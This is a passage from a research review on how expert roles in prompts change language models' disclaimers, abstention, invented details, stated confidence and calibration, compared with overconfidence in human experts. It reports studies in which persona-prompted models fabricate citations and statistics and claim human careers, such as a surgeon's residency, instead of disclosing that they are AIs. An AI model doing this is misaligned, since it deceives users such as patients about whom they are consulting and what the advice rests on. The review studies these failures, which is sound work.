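Part of this difference is sensible, because a clinician has less need to be told to consult a clinician. The results show that models adjust their disclaimers to the expertise of the person asking, but they don't cover prompts that assign the expertise to the model. A prompt that calls the model a doctor makes "I'm not a doctor" inconsistent with its instructions, which is a reason to expect fewer such disclaimers.

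Some models may already give so few disclaimers that an experiment could hardly detect a further fall. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. *Curbside Chatbots* reports higher rates, probably because it used different questions and a different definition of a disclaimer.

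The closest evidence to a direct count of abstentions is the Wharton experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, when told it was an expert in an unrelated field, often declined to answer questions it might have answered correctly.

A direct instruction is better suited than an expert role to getting a model to admit its limits. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt that told models not to guess when the evidence was insufficient and to reply "I don't know". The models abstained more often on questions that called for it, and they didn't answer significantly fewer of the others. The prompt described the model only as "a helpful assistant", so the improvement didn't depend on giving it an expert or humble role.

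### Invented details

A precise figure or citation can make a sentence sound certain without emphatic wording, and a count of hedges would miss this. Ji and colleagues compared replies to real users' requests with and without the role the user had assigned, and one of their scores was for "non-fabrication". A judge model checked each reply for statistics, citations, web addresses, names and quotations that had no support in the conversation. The judge didn't look anything up, so the score measures unsupported detail rather than error, and a correct figure that the replying model remembered from training could lower it.

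The table shows each model's change in this score and its loss in instruction-following, both in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the role made the replies worse.

| Model | Non-fabrication score with no role (1 to 5) | Change with a role | p-value | Change in instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.63 | −2.45 | < 0.0001 | −24.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.70 | −1.60 | < 0.001 | −26.95 |
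| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.73 | +0.05 | 0.908 | −27.06 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.78 | −0.67 | 0.103 | −28.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | +0.91 | < 0.0001 | −20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.78 | −0.95 | 0.017 | −16.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | −1.59 | < 0.0001 | −29.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.80 | −0.84 | 0.027 | −30.14 |

According to the abstract, roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity", but the table supports this only for some models. Five of the eight models got significantly worse, two showed no clear change, and GPT-5.4 got significantly better. After a standard correction for running eight tests, the declines in Claude and Llama would no longer be significant, leaving only those in Gemini and the two smallest Qwen models.

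The changes look small partly because the scores were already close to the maximum of 5. Qwen3.5-4B's distance from a perfect score grew by a third when it was given a role, while GPT-5.4's shrank by about two-fifths. Ji and colleagues also calculated percentages by dividing each change by 5, although a scale from 1 to 5 spans only four points. Dividing by 4 would make every change in non-fabrication a quarter larger.

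The two kinds of change are not directly comparable either, because instruction-following is scored more strictly. A reply with one invented citation might fail one checklist item and keep most of its score, but a single comma in a reply that should have none counts as a complete failure. This stricter scoring partly explains why the losses in instruction-following are much larger.

Side-by-side comparisons were less favourable to roles. When the judge compared two replies to the same request for unsupported details, it preferred the reply given with a role in only 22% to 36% of cases, depending on the model. But these figures don't distinguish losses from ties, and ties are likely when most replies contain few or no invented details. The comparisons covered six of the models, excluding GPT-5.4 and Claude.

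The estimated size of the effect also depends on which model judges the replies. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of replies from Qwen3.5-397B. The estimated effect ranged from −0.02 on the five-point scale, with the Qwen model as judge, to −0.20 with Claude Opus 4.8. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the main judge on this measure, and Ji and colleagues treat the scores as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

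The adjustment for length showed that longer replies explain much of the decline. Among pairs of Qwen replies of similar length, those with a role scored slightly higher, by 0.05. But the role made the replies longer, and any details the model invented to fill them can still mislead users.

Ji and colleagues read through 321 replies in which Qwen3.5-397B gave unsupported details. These made up 7.3% of its replies with a role. The most common unsupported details were statistics, at 32.7%, followed by names of institutions and other entities, at 25.2%.

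In an extreme example, a user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, and later in the conversation it added a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe" and the signature of an invented hospital doctor. The non-fabrication score dropped from 5.0 to 2.6, but the refusal had received the maximum score because it contained no details to check. If roles make refusals rarer in general, fewer refusals account for part of the average decline in this score.

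Models also follow instructions less well when given a role, which matters for caution too. Roles interfered most with instructions about the content of a reply, such as words to use or avoid, its length, and a fixed closing phrase, and less with instructions about titles and section labels. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a type of salary payment in German and prohibited commas. With no role, the model gave only the pattern. When told it was an analyst, it kept commas out of the pattern but added an explanation that contained four.

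"Tell me how sure you are" and "say so if you don't know" are also instructions about content, so an expert role in the same prompt might make a model less likely to follow them. Ji and colleagues did not test such instructions, but their results are a reason to check that a model still follows a request for caution when the prompt also gives it a role.

### Invented careers

Some models given a professional role also invent a career to match. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) assigned sixteen open models the roles of neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner and classical musician. For comparison, Diep also used an empty system prompt and one that described an AI assistant. In each conversation, Diep asked the same four questions in order: how the model had acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what its limits were, and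 how it knew that its explanations of itself were accurate.

Another model, used as a judge, labeled whether each of the 19,200 replies acknowledged coming from an AI. Replies counted even if they did so indirectly, such as by mentioning training data or denying human experience. The judge's labels matched Diep's own on 94.9% of the 177 replies available for comparison.

With the two neutral prompts, models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of replies. With the professional roles, the average was 36.2%, ranging from 24.0% for the neurosurgeon to 60.1% for the financial adviser. When Diep asked how the neurosurgeon had acquired its expertise, only 3.8% of replies acknowledged being an AI. By the fourth question the figure was about 37%, though the wording of that question, which refers to the model's "cognition", may have prompted the acknowledgment.

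Under professional roles, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged being an AI in 2.8% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 74.2%. Larger models did not reliably do so more often.

In the neurosurgeon role, Llama 4 Scout claimed to have completed medical school and a six-year residency and performed thousands of operations over 25 years. Later in the same conversation, it acknowledged uncertainty and limits to its knowledge, but described them as a human surgeon's limits. Such answers could score as suitably modest on a test for hedging. Diep did not count replies that invented a career separately from those that simply left out any mention of AI.

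The cause may be the human identity in these prompts rather than the expertise. The neurosurgeon prompt described "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience", which is a biography as well as a claim of skill. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in roles with no expertise. When they asked six models directly whether they were human or AI, roles such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane reduced how often most of the models said they were AI from almost 100% to under 50%. By contrast, IBM's Socrates, whose original role was an expert AI assistant, told a user that it was "an AI program".

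The prompt "You are a world-class physicist" falls between these cases because it implies a person but gives no life story. None of these experiments shows how often a model given that prompt would acknowledge being an AI.

The problem extends to commercial models, though Diep tested only open ones. *RealityTest* (2026) gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, then asked them questions that people had written to find out whether they were talking to a machine. When asked directly, 17 text models disclosed that they were machines in 8% to 92% of cases. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o, 86% for GPT-5.1 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a further test, six of the best text and speech models disclosed this in 75% to 91% of cases with no role and 52% to 78% with one.

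Question wording explained more of the variation in text models' replies than the choice of model did. Diep used one wording for each question and each role, so other wordings could give quite different percentages.

### Permission to answer honestly

Diep also tried to get models to disclose that they were AIs without removing the role. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon prompt, models did so in 22.7% of replies. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%, even though that wording makes the pretence explicit.

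The successful sentence affected the models very differently. Mistral-7B went from 0% to 87.5%, two Gemma models stayed close to zero, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 13.5% to 5.5%. Most of the models, though, were able to acknowledge being an AI while in the role, so inability can't explain their low rate under the original prompt.

The sentence may work because it is specific. A model can follow "Always prioritize honesty" by answering as an honest neurosurgeon would. "Your true nature" implies that the model is something other than the neurosurgeon, and it specifies which question calls for honesty. The system prompt that raised abstention was also specific about when to say "I don't know".

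Disclosure matters because how much to trust advice depends partly on who gives it. A patient may reasonably give more weight to a surgeon who has operated on thousands of people than to a program trained on text, and a program that claims such a career misleads her about which one she is consulting. Diep did not measure readers' reactions, and whether readers trust credentials more than they should is a separate question.

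A disclosure rate does not measure calibration, and Diep recorded neither the models' confidence nor their accuracy. A model could acknowledge being an AI in every reply and still be 99% sure of wrong answers, or it could claim a surgical career and still give well-calibrated probabilities about brain tumours. A calibration test could include confident false claims such as "I completed a six-year residency", but the result would show how reliable the model is about its own history, while a patient needs to know how reliable it is about the tumour.

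## Why would a role change confidence when knowledge stays the same?

Models answer about as accurately with an expert role as without one, yet the superforecaster role made forecasts bolder, and personality roles raised some confidence scores and lowered others. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one could be true, but each predicts something different about an expert role.

| Explanation | What the role would change | Prediction |
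|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The kind of speaker the model imitates | Confidence rises or falls with the stereotype of the profession |
| Separate rating | The rating more than the answer | Stated confidence moves while accuracy stays the same |
| Self-assessment | A general estimate of the model's own competence | Confidence rises and abstention falls in every subject |
| Authorship | The extra trust an answer gets for being the model's own | Confidence rises in the model's own answers but not in the same answers from somebody else |

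No published experiment appears to test all four on expert roles. Most of the evidence comes from general research on how models produce confidence.

### Imitating the profession

A language model learns from human-written text, so telling it that it is a physician makes it more likely to write the way physicians do. If its confidence comes from this imitation, it might sound sure as a trader and hesitant as a statistician, even though its knowledge is the same. Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, and they link the extra depth more to a change of style than to better facts.

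Models associate hedging with low competence, at least when they judge other people's answers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how models assess job interview answers in hedged and confident versions with the same technical content. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters credited 7 of 11 confident answers with at least a basic understanding, and rated the hedged versions lower. If the same association shapes a model's own writing, a role that implies competence should remove hedges. But the sample is tiny, and a model may not write by the standard it uses to judge answers.

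Models may also adopt a role only in part. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge and then asked who it was. It replied that it was "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. When they steered it away from its usual assistant character, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it ran, it answered, "I am the gavel". A model playing an assistant who is playing a judge might keep much of the assistant's usual confidence, which could be one reason short expert roles often have little effect.

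### Answering and rating as separate steps

When a model writes an answer and then "90% confident", a prompt might affect the number more than it affects the answer. This would explain the gap between accuracy and stated confidence that Xu and colleagues reported.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the two steps inside open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. They fitted one linear formula to predict from this activity how often the model would get a question right, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both formulas worked fairly well, but they relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activity. The cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a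 right angle.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also have a cosine close to zero. The steering results are more persuasive. Adding the pattern for high stated confidence to Llama-3.1-8B raised its average confidence on MMLU questions from 48.5% to 88.3%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18.9%. In this test, the model rated its chance of answering correctly without giving an answer. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was answering and rating in the same reply, stronger steering also made it less accurate. Answering and rating confidence are therefore easier to separate when the model doesn't do both in the same reply.

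*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's confidence can change a great deal while its accuracy stays the same. Two small models answered factual questions, then rated their confidence in those answers in a second step. The researchers replaced wrong answers with right ones and traced which parts of the model had been inflating its confidence in the wrong ones. These were mainly a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Steering these components during the rating step, after the answers were already written, reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.063, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146.

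A role could raise or lower a model's stated confidence without changing how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the stated confidence of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters to estimates that a formula computed from its internal activity. Both did this about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the formula. Stated confidence was too high at the upper end, where answers given at 93% were right 70% of the time.

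Stated confidence may partly reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer, separately from whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. A later prompt showed each model its answer and asked whether to send it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities did not reliably differ in how well they predicted the two. For the four models that did not reason at length, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder predicted the decision to commit with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

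Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly expresses its readiness to stand by an answer. People expect experts to give answers and defend them, so an expert role might increase this readiness, and therefore the stated confidence, without any new evidence that the answer is right.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B assessed its answer immediately after giving it, stored that assessment, and retrieved it when it had to state its confidence. When the researchers transplanted the stored activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The stored assessment also contained information about stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

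In experiments, a role in the system prompt comes before the answer, so it can influence the model's assessment of its answer as that assessment forms. If the role appears only in the later request for a rating, the model has already made the assessment, and the role can influence only how the model uses it.

### A belief about one's own competence

An expert role might also make a model treat itself as competent in general. The best evidence that a general self-assessment can affect behaviour comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self, such as "I am incapable", shape how people react to events, what they notice and whether they try. They use "belief" to mean a pattern in a model's responses and make no claim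 about experience.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who believed they were worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. They then trained six versions of each of ten open models, one for each belief, on about 340 reactions per belief. A questionnaire offered the models replies that expressed these beliefs in other ways, such as explanations of why something had happened. The models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

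The most relevant test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The researchers first checked which questions each version of the model answered correctly. They then added an "I don't know" option and measured the probability each version gave it. The table covers only questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions had answered correctly.

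| Model | "I don't know", incapable version | "I don't know", capable version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first training run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

Without the extra option, the two versions got almost the same number of questions right, so lost knowledge can't explain the difference. Copied wording can't explain it either, since "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies.

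Believing it was incapable made a model more likely to say "I don't know" by about the same amount whether or not it could answer the question, so the "incapable" versions did not become better at recognising their mistakes. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two versions was 16.7 points on the questions both had got right and 15.8 points on the whole set. The other models show the same pattern.

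Wu and colleagues also looked for the belief in the models' internal activity. They measured how training had changed this activity on 12 questionnaire items about immediate thoughts, then added the average change to a single layer of the original model. This shifted its choices on the other kinds of item towards the belief, by up to 30% to 60% as much as training had. The result supports the idea that one direction in the models' activity carries part of the belief, but the researchers tested the direction only on questionnaire choices, not on "I don't know" answers.

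An expert role is given in a prompt, so the prompt-only versions of the experiment are a closer comparison than the trained ones. Wu and colleagues gave four models the belief as a single sentence, as a longer description, or as that description with sample replies. They tested four behaviours, including answering "I don't know" and stopping after being told an answer was wrong. The prompts reproduced the effects of training in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and model. Both failures were on competence tasks in Qwen3-8B, one of which was answering "I don't know". On that task, training had produced a difference of 15.8 points, but the single sentence produced only 2.2. In the other three models, the single sentence produced differences of 2.6 to 8.5 points.

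On another competence task, the same sentence made Qwen3-8B 32 points more likely to give up on hard problems, so the prompt did affect its behavior.

A prompt may work by imitation even where it has the same effect as training. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how similar the wording of the questionnaire replies was to that of the training replies, and the trained models still favoured their own belief. After the same adjustment, this preference almost disappeared in models prompted with the longer description. Those models may have been choosing replies that sounded like the character in the prompt. The adjustment covered only the questionnaire, so we can't tell from it whether imitation also explains the "I don't know" answers.

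Applying these results to expert roles requires two further assumptions. The first is that the "capable" belief itself changes a model's behavior. The experiment compares "capable" with "incapable" models, whereas a user who adds an expert role is comparing an expert with the ordinary model. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the original models chose "I don't know" on these questions, so the "incapable" belief could account for the entire difference. The second assumption is that a credential in one field has the same effect as general capability. "Capable" describes somebody who copes well with life in general, while "You are a world-class physicist" needn't imply any skill in law or cooking.

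The results for stated confidence are less specific to competence. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was about 2.3 points lower in the "incapable" versions than in the "capable" ones, and about 2.4 points lower in the "worthless" versions than in the "worthy" ones. A generally negative outlook could explain both drops. A flattering role might therefore raise stated confidence because it is positive, even if it doesn't mention expertise.

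### Whose answer is it?

Confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) gave six open models MMLU questions, each with a possible answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message.

The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a written percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. They also ran a smaller test on GPT-5.2.

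| Measure | Rise in ECE, average of six open models | Rise in confidence, average of six (points) | Rise in ECE, GPT-5.2 | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.098 | 15.8 | 0.077 | 7.6 |
| Written percentage | 0.179 | 18.1 | 0.087 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 0.261 | 26.8 | 0.113 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. When models stated their confidence as written percentages, ECE rose by 0.347 in Qwen3-30B but by only 0.020 in Llama 3.1 70B, which was not statistically significant. On average, the effect also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options, though it was usually smaller.

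The ECE figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. The models rated all four options for each MMLU question, and only one can be right, so average accuracy was 25% by design. Their confidence in the four options added up to well over 100% even when the answers were presented as the user's, so any further rise made calibration worse. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it has chosen, which is right much more often.

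The two prompts also asked about "your answer" and "the answer" respectively, so part of the effect may come from that difference in wording. A tendency to flatter users can't explain the result, since it would raise confidence in the user's answers instead.

Models are also less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer after advice from a supposed second model. It switched in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. A visible answer might have some influence regardless of who wrote it, so this is less direct evidence about authorship.

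Neither experiment used an expert role. A model writes its answers with or without a role, so its extra confidence in them is already part of the no-role baseline. This extra confidence can explain the effect of a role only if the role increases it. Researchers could test this by repeating the authorship experiment with and without "You are an expert". If the role raised confidence equally in the model's answers and the user's, authorship would not be the reason.

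### Deciding whether to answer at all

An expert role could make a model abstain less often in two ways. It could raise the model's confidence, or it could lower the level of confidence the model needs before it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separate the two with this equation:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D)

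C is the model's confidence in its chosen answer, measured before it has the option to abstain, and D is a score for the question's difficulty. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and the researchers estimate the three β values from the model's behaviour. Abstaining and answering are equally likely when confidence is at the threshold:

C* = −(β₀ + β₂D) / β₁

Gemma 3 27B abstained less when the researchers steered it towards higher confidence, and more when they steered it towards lower confidence. Most of the effect came from the change in confidence, not from a change in how the model used its confidence to decide whether to abstain.

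The results from Wu and colleagues look more like a change in the threshold for answering. In Qwen3-8B, the "incapable" and "worthless" beliefs lowered stated confidence by similar amounts, 1.50 and 1.39 points relative to their positive counterparts. But "incapable" raised the probability of "I don't know" by 15.8 percentage points and "worthless" by only 0.8, so something other than stated confidence must have caused most of that difference. A belief about competence could therefore affect whether a model answers much more than it affects the confidence it states when it answers.

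Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced this decision through the layers of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

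They next searched for the components that controlled the difference between the two scores, and found that these made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity contained information that the questions had no answer.

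Strengthening the late components made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions but also decline more questions they should have answered, the same trade-off that the "incapable" belief produced. A small separate program that read the activity of the individual components did better. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone, so the models were not using all the information they had.

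An expert role might strengthen the early push towards answering, or weaken the later correction. Nguyen and colleagues did not test roles, and they studied only questions without an answer, not wrong answers to ordinary questions. But researchers could use their method to test whether a role helps the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones or shifts the scores equally for both, which would be a change of threshold.

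### Which explanations does the evidence favour?

The explanation with the strongest experimental support is that a model answers a question and rates its confidence in separate steps. Researchers have changed the stated confidence by intervening in the rating step after the answer was fixed. This explains how a role could change confidence without changing accuracy, but it doesn't predict whether an expert role should raise or lower confidence. It also can't explain why models make bolder forecasts in the superforecaster role, because a forecast has no separate confidence rating.

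Imitation explains the direction of the change in confidence better than a general belief in competence does. Conscientious and careless characters had different effects on confidence, and demographic roles lowered some models' estimates of their own scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused questions outside its assigned field, as a cautious specialist might, whereas a general belief in its own competence should have made it more willing to answer. GPT-5.2 was slightly less confident with an expert prompt, which is also evidence against the idea that claims of expertise always raise confidence.

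A role may change the model's general self-assessment, which could especially explain changes in abstention, but the best evidence for this comes from models trained to act as if they were incapable. Authorship explains well why models are overconfident without a role, but nobody has shown that an expert role strengthens its effect. Most likely, a role changes the kind of speaker the model imitates, and stated confidence can change with the speaker because it depends only partly on whether the answer is right.

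## Are human experts overconfident, and does feeling expert make it worse?

If a language model with an expert role partly imitates experts, its confidence may depend on how sure real experts are, which varies a great deal. When American weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. When chief financial officers give a range that should contain the stock market's return 80% of the time, the return falls within it 36% of the time. Both groups know their subjects, but the forecasters work on a more predictable problem and find out the next day whether they were right.

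Telling a model it is an expert doesn't give it knowledge or practice, so the closest human parallel comes from experiments that made people feel expert without teaching them anything. In one, an easy quiz led people to claim that they knew of places that don't exist. The evidence that feeling expert also makes people closed-minded is weaker, because only some ways of making people feel expert produce the effect.

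### Weather, pneumonia and the stock market

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its rain forecasts nationwide since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from this programme and from experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Across thousands of forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s, the frequency of rain was close to the stated probability over most of the scale.

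Forecasters also did well with ranges. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), Murphy and Winkler had them give intervals for the day's highest or lowest temperature. When forecasters chose the width themselves, their 50% intervals contained the temperature about 45% of the time and their 75% intervals about 73%. The sample was small, but few other groups of experts have been so well calibrated.

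Physicians judging pneumonia did much worse. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) compared chest X-rays with nine physicians' estimates of the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 outpatients with a cough. When the physicians put the probability at almost 90%, only about a fifth of the patients had pneumonia.

The physicians still recognized which symptoms were more informative, so their estimates had some value for ranking patients. These may have been too high partly because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and a physician who has decided to investigate may state a probability that justifies the decision. Kumaran found something similar in language models, whose stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the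 answer was right.

More information can also raise confidence with little improvement in accuracy. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a case study of one man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence. From the first instalment to the last, average accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25.

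The psychologists were not significantly more accurate than the students, although a group of eight is too small to rule out a modest advantage. All the questions were about one patient, who may have been unusually hard to predict. Still, confidence rose by 20 points while accuracy hardly changed, and people worry that telling a model it is an expert will have the same effect.

Across a wider range of cases, clinicians' confidence is somewhat related to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of mental health clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between the two. That is weak evidence that confidence distinguishes right judgments from wrong ones, and it doesn't show whether the clinicians were too confident on average.

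*Managerial miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of returns fell inside them. In uncertain times the executives lowered the bottom of the range, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst then. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market also tended to be miscalibrated about their own firms.

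The number of forecasts makes the 36% look more precise than it is. Many executives predicted the same market return, so one crash could make most of them miss at once, and ten years contain only ten one-year returns that don't overlap. Even so, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, followed finance chiefs for twelve years and found that their central forecasts were unbiased. The executives' ranges were too narrow, rather than simply too optimistic.

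Political experts were overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to forecast events over nearly two decades. They typically divided their probabilities among three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Events they considered impossible or almost impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of those they considered certain or almost certain did not happen.

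Tetlock found that specialists forecast hardly any better in their own fields than experts from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, so some knowledge helped, but the benefit levelled off quickly. Experts who explained events with one big idea were more overconfident than those who drew on many, especially when making long-range forecasts in their own fields. Experts whom the media sought out most also tended to be more overconfident. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or public attention may make experts more confident.

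### Experts and novices on the same questions

Overconfidence among experts doesn't show that expertise causes it, because novices may be just as overconfident. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) has the cleanest comparison, in which each participant served as an expert on one subject and a novice on another. The participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. They all answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the technology industry, giving for each a low and a high value that they were 90% confident would contain the true answer. They were told that this meant expecting about four of their 40 ranges to miss it.

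Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the proportion of students who came from San Diego. On these, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts had better information, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, which cancelled the advantage.

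A rough model shows how that happens. Suppose that the distance from the middle of the interval to the true value follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. If w is half the width of the interval, the hit rate is:

H = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1

If an expert's errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, an interval extending w on either side of the estimate has a hit rate of 2Φ(w/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. An expert who knows more has a smaller σ, so the hit rate rises if w stays the same, but it doesn't change if w shrinks in the same proportion. A 90% hit rate requires a w/σ of 1.64, whereas the experts' 44% corresponds to 0.58. By this estimate, they needed intervals almost three times as wide to reach 90%.

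The other questions asked for quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, and here experts did have a better hit rate, 43% compared with 36%. The difference came mainly from students answering questions about the technology industry, where the correct values averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for questions about the university. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their intervals wide enough for such large numbers.

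Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper had similar results. Advertising, oil and investment professionals gave intervals that should have contained the true value 90% or 95% of the time, but typically contained it 40% to 60% of the time. Professional currency forecasters made better central predictions than well-informed novices, but both groups' 90% intervals contained the true value only 40% to 56% of the time. Graduate finance students were more overconfident than undergraduates about share prices, although the two groups made very similar predictions.

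Auditors did far better. Their 98% intervals for account balances contained the right figure 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide. But their experience as auditors may not explain this, because the researchers had trained them in detail on how to express probabilities and let them revise their answers, and the study had no novice group.

Some philosophers think these results make people look more irrational than they are. In *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that people trade accuracy for informativeness. An estimate that the population of the United Kingdom is between 1 million and 1 billion is certain to be right but gives the listener almost no information. In most conversations a narrower range is more useful, and people may carry the habit of giving one into the laboratory.

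This is a good explanation of why experts give narrow intervals. A buyer who hears that a house will sell for between $480,000 and $520,000 learns something useful even if the price turns out to be $525,000. But being useful doesn't make the "90%" correct. McKenzie and colleagues told participants how many misses to expect, and a reader who plans around a 90% interval will still find the true value outside it more than half of the time.

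People also expect expertise to improve calibration more than it does. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected novices' intervals to contain the truth 48% of the time and experts' 75% of the time. Their guess for novices was fairly close to the actual 41%, but they expected expertise to add 27 points and it added three. They correctly predicted that experts would be closer to the truth and give narrower ranges, but apparently didn't consider that narrower ranges miss more often.

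### Three meanings of overconfidence

The executives' narrow ranges and Oskamp's rising confidence ratings are different kinds of error. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is rating yourself too highly relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is correct, for example by giving too narrow a range.

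If xᵢ is a person's actual score on a test, xⱼ is somebody else's, and E marks the person's own estimate of each, the first two are:

Overestimation = E(xᵢ) − xᵢ

Overplacement = [E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)] − (xᵢ − xⱼ)

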